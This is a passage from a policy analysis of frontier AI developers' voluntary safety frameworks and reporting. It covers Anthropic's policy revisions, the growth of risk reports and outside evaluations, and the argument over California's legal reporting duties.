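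Openly dropping a pledge can still be informative. Suppose a company that intends to pause would drop its pledge 10% of the time, and one that does not would drop it 50% of the time. A reader who had put the chance of a pause at 50% should lower it to about 17% after the company drops the pledge. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, so the announcement changed its view less. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, readers would have learned too late that a pause was unlikely.

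Anthropic's change log offers further evidence, because readers can check what happened to its rules as they were about to become costly. Anthropic lists several such cases:

- In 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, saying that a rushed test would be worse.
- In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its next security standard had to cover. It activated that standard the same month.
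- On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the duty to publish a case that the company had reduced the resulting risks.

Each change had a reasonable defence. In the last case, Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded the model was below the threshold. But together the changes suggest that Anthropic's rules are most likely to loosen when they are about to become a burden. A promise about a distant threshold therefore deserves less trust than a safeguard that is already running.

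Some revisions did not loosen the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It also announced that it had met two of its published safety goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals. Another April revision stated that Anthropic remained free to pause, but this added almost nothing because any company can do so.

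Some other weakened commitments were harder to notice. xAI's final framework omitted the thresholds in its draft, and readers had to compare the two documents to find out. It is clearly better for a developer to announce such a change and publish a marked-up copy, but this protects the public no more than making the change silently.

### Has reporting grown anyway?

In some ways voluntary reporting has expanded under competition. One company had a safety framework in September 2023, and twelve did by the end of 2025. In May 2025 Anthropic had published only a forerunner of a risk report, but by August 2026 it had published a full one of 186 pages. The report includes a section on the limits of its own argument, a detailed account of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude's review is of limited value as a safeguard, but the other two give critics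 specific claims to dispute.

Outside review has grown too, from one METR employee's three-week test at Anthropic in March 2026 to embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI in November. Six companies have also signed the White House accord.

Voluntary reporting has therefore survived competition, but its growth is uneven. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still had no published framework in July 2026, and the average score in Stanford's transparency index fell in 2025. Outside access can also shrink within weeks, as Apollo reported of its pilot at OpenAI.

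It is also unclear how much of the growth was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Without those deadlines, the companies might have written much less. The extra text also didn't always bind the companies more tightly, since some of the fuller frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or a clear decision-maker.

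Readers can rely on what a developer has already published without assuming that it will keep publishing. A test result published with its full method remains useful even if the developer releases its next model without a model card. Anyone whose plans depend on future cards needs a binding commitment. A large customer could get one by requiring the card in its contract, with a right to cancel if the developer fails to publish it. The public has no such contract, so it needs a law that requires publication.

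### The argument over legal duties

Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is also an argument for regulation. If a candid company loses sales or time only because its rivals stay silent, a rule that binds them all removes much of the disadvantage. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, which states that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. GovAI argues that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for stronger rules.

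*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of California's law, makes a different case. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for better evidence. Reporting duties can produce that evidence while leaving companies some freedom over their methods. Voluntary reports do this less well, because companies can choose to tell lawmakers very little.

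Singer and colleagues think California has more to do. They want it to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The contributors know the subject well, but the study discloses that one of the writers has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Opponents argue that mandates turn reporting into a legal exercise. A company that can be fined for a false statement has reason to let lawyers remove any sentence that might later look wrong. Staff who once wrote what they thought readers should know may write only what the statute lists. The legal minimum may then become the norm, and risks the statute leaves out may get less attention.

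Anthropic's documents partly support this argument. The company meets its statutory duties through a separate compliance framework and puts its more ambitious safety goals in a roadmap that it describes as "not hard commitments". It says the roadmap is much more detailed than the law requires. Readers therefore get more information, but the most demanding goals are in a document that a regulator would probably find harder to enforce. Anthropic attributes the change to competition and the difficulty of the safeguards, not to legal risk.

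However, at least one company has published something embarrassing despite the threat of fines under California's law. Anthropic admitted its lapse with the bioweapon filters more than seven months after the law took effect. The law also exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which should reduce the need for defensive wording.

A minimal report would also be an improvement for some companies. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and customers would have learned more from even ten pages written by a lawyer. The danger is greater with the companies that disclose the most, because they have more to cut. Lawyers can make an explanation vague much more easily than a date or a score. Lawmakers could therefore reduce the danger by requiring a short list of specific facts, such as the tests a company ran, their dates, the scores and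 the model version, and by protecting any honest commentary the company adds.

California's filings cannot yet show which side is right. The state keeps them confidential, and its first public digest will be anonymised, so readers won't be able to use it to compare developers. System cards are public, so researchers could compare each developer's last card before the law with its latest one, judging both cards by the same reporting standard and separating the content the statute requires from the rest. If lawyers are taking over, the required parts should have become more uniform and less specific, and the optional parts should have shrunk.
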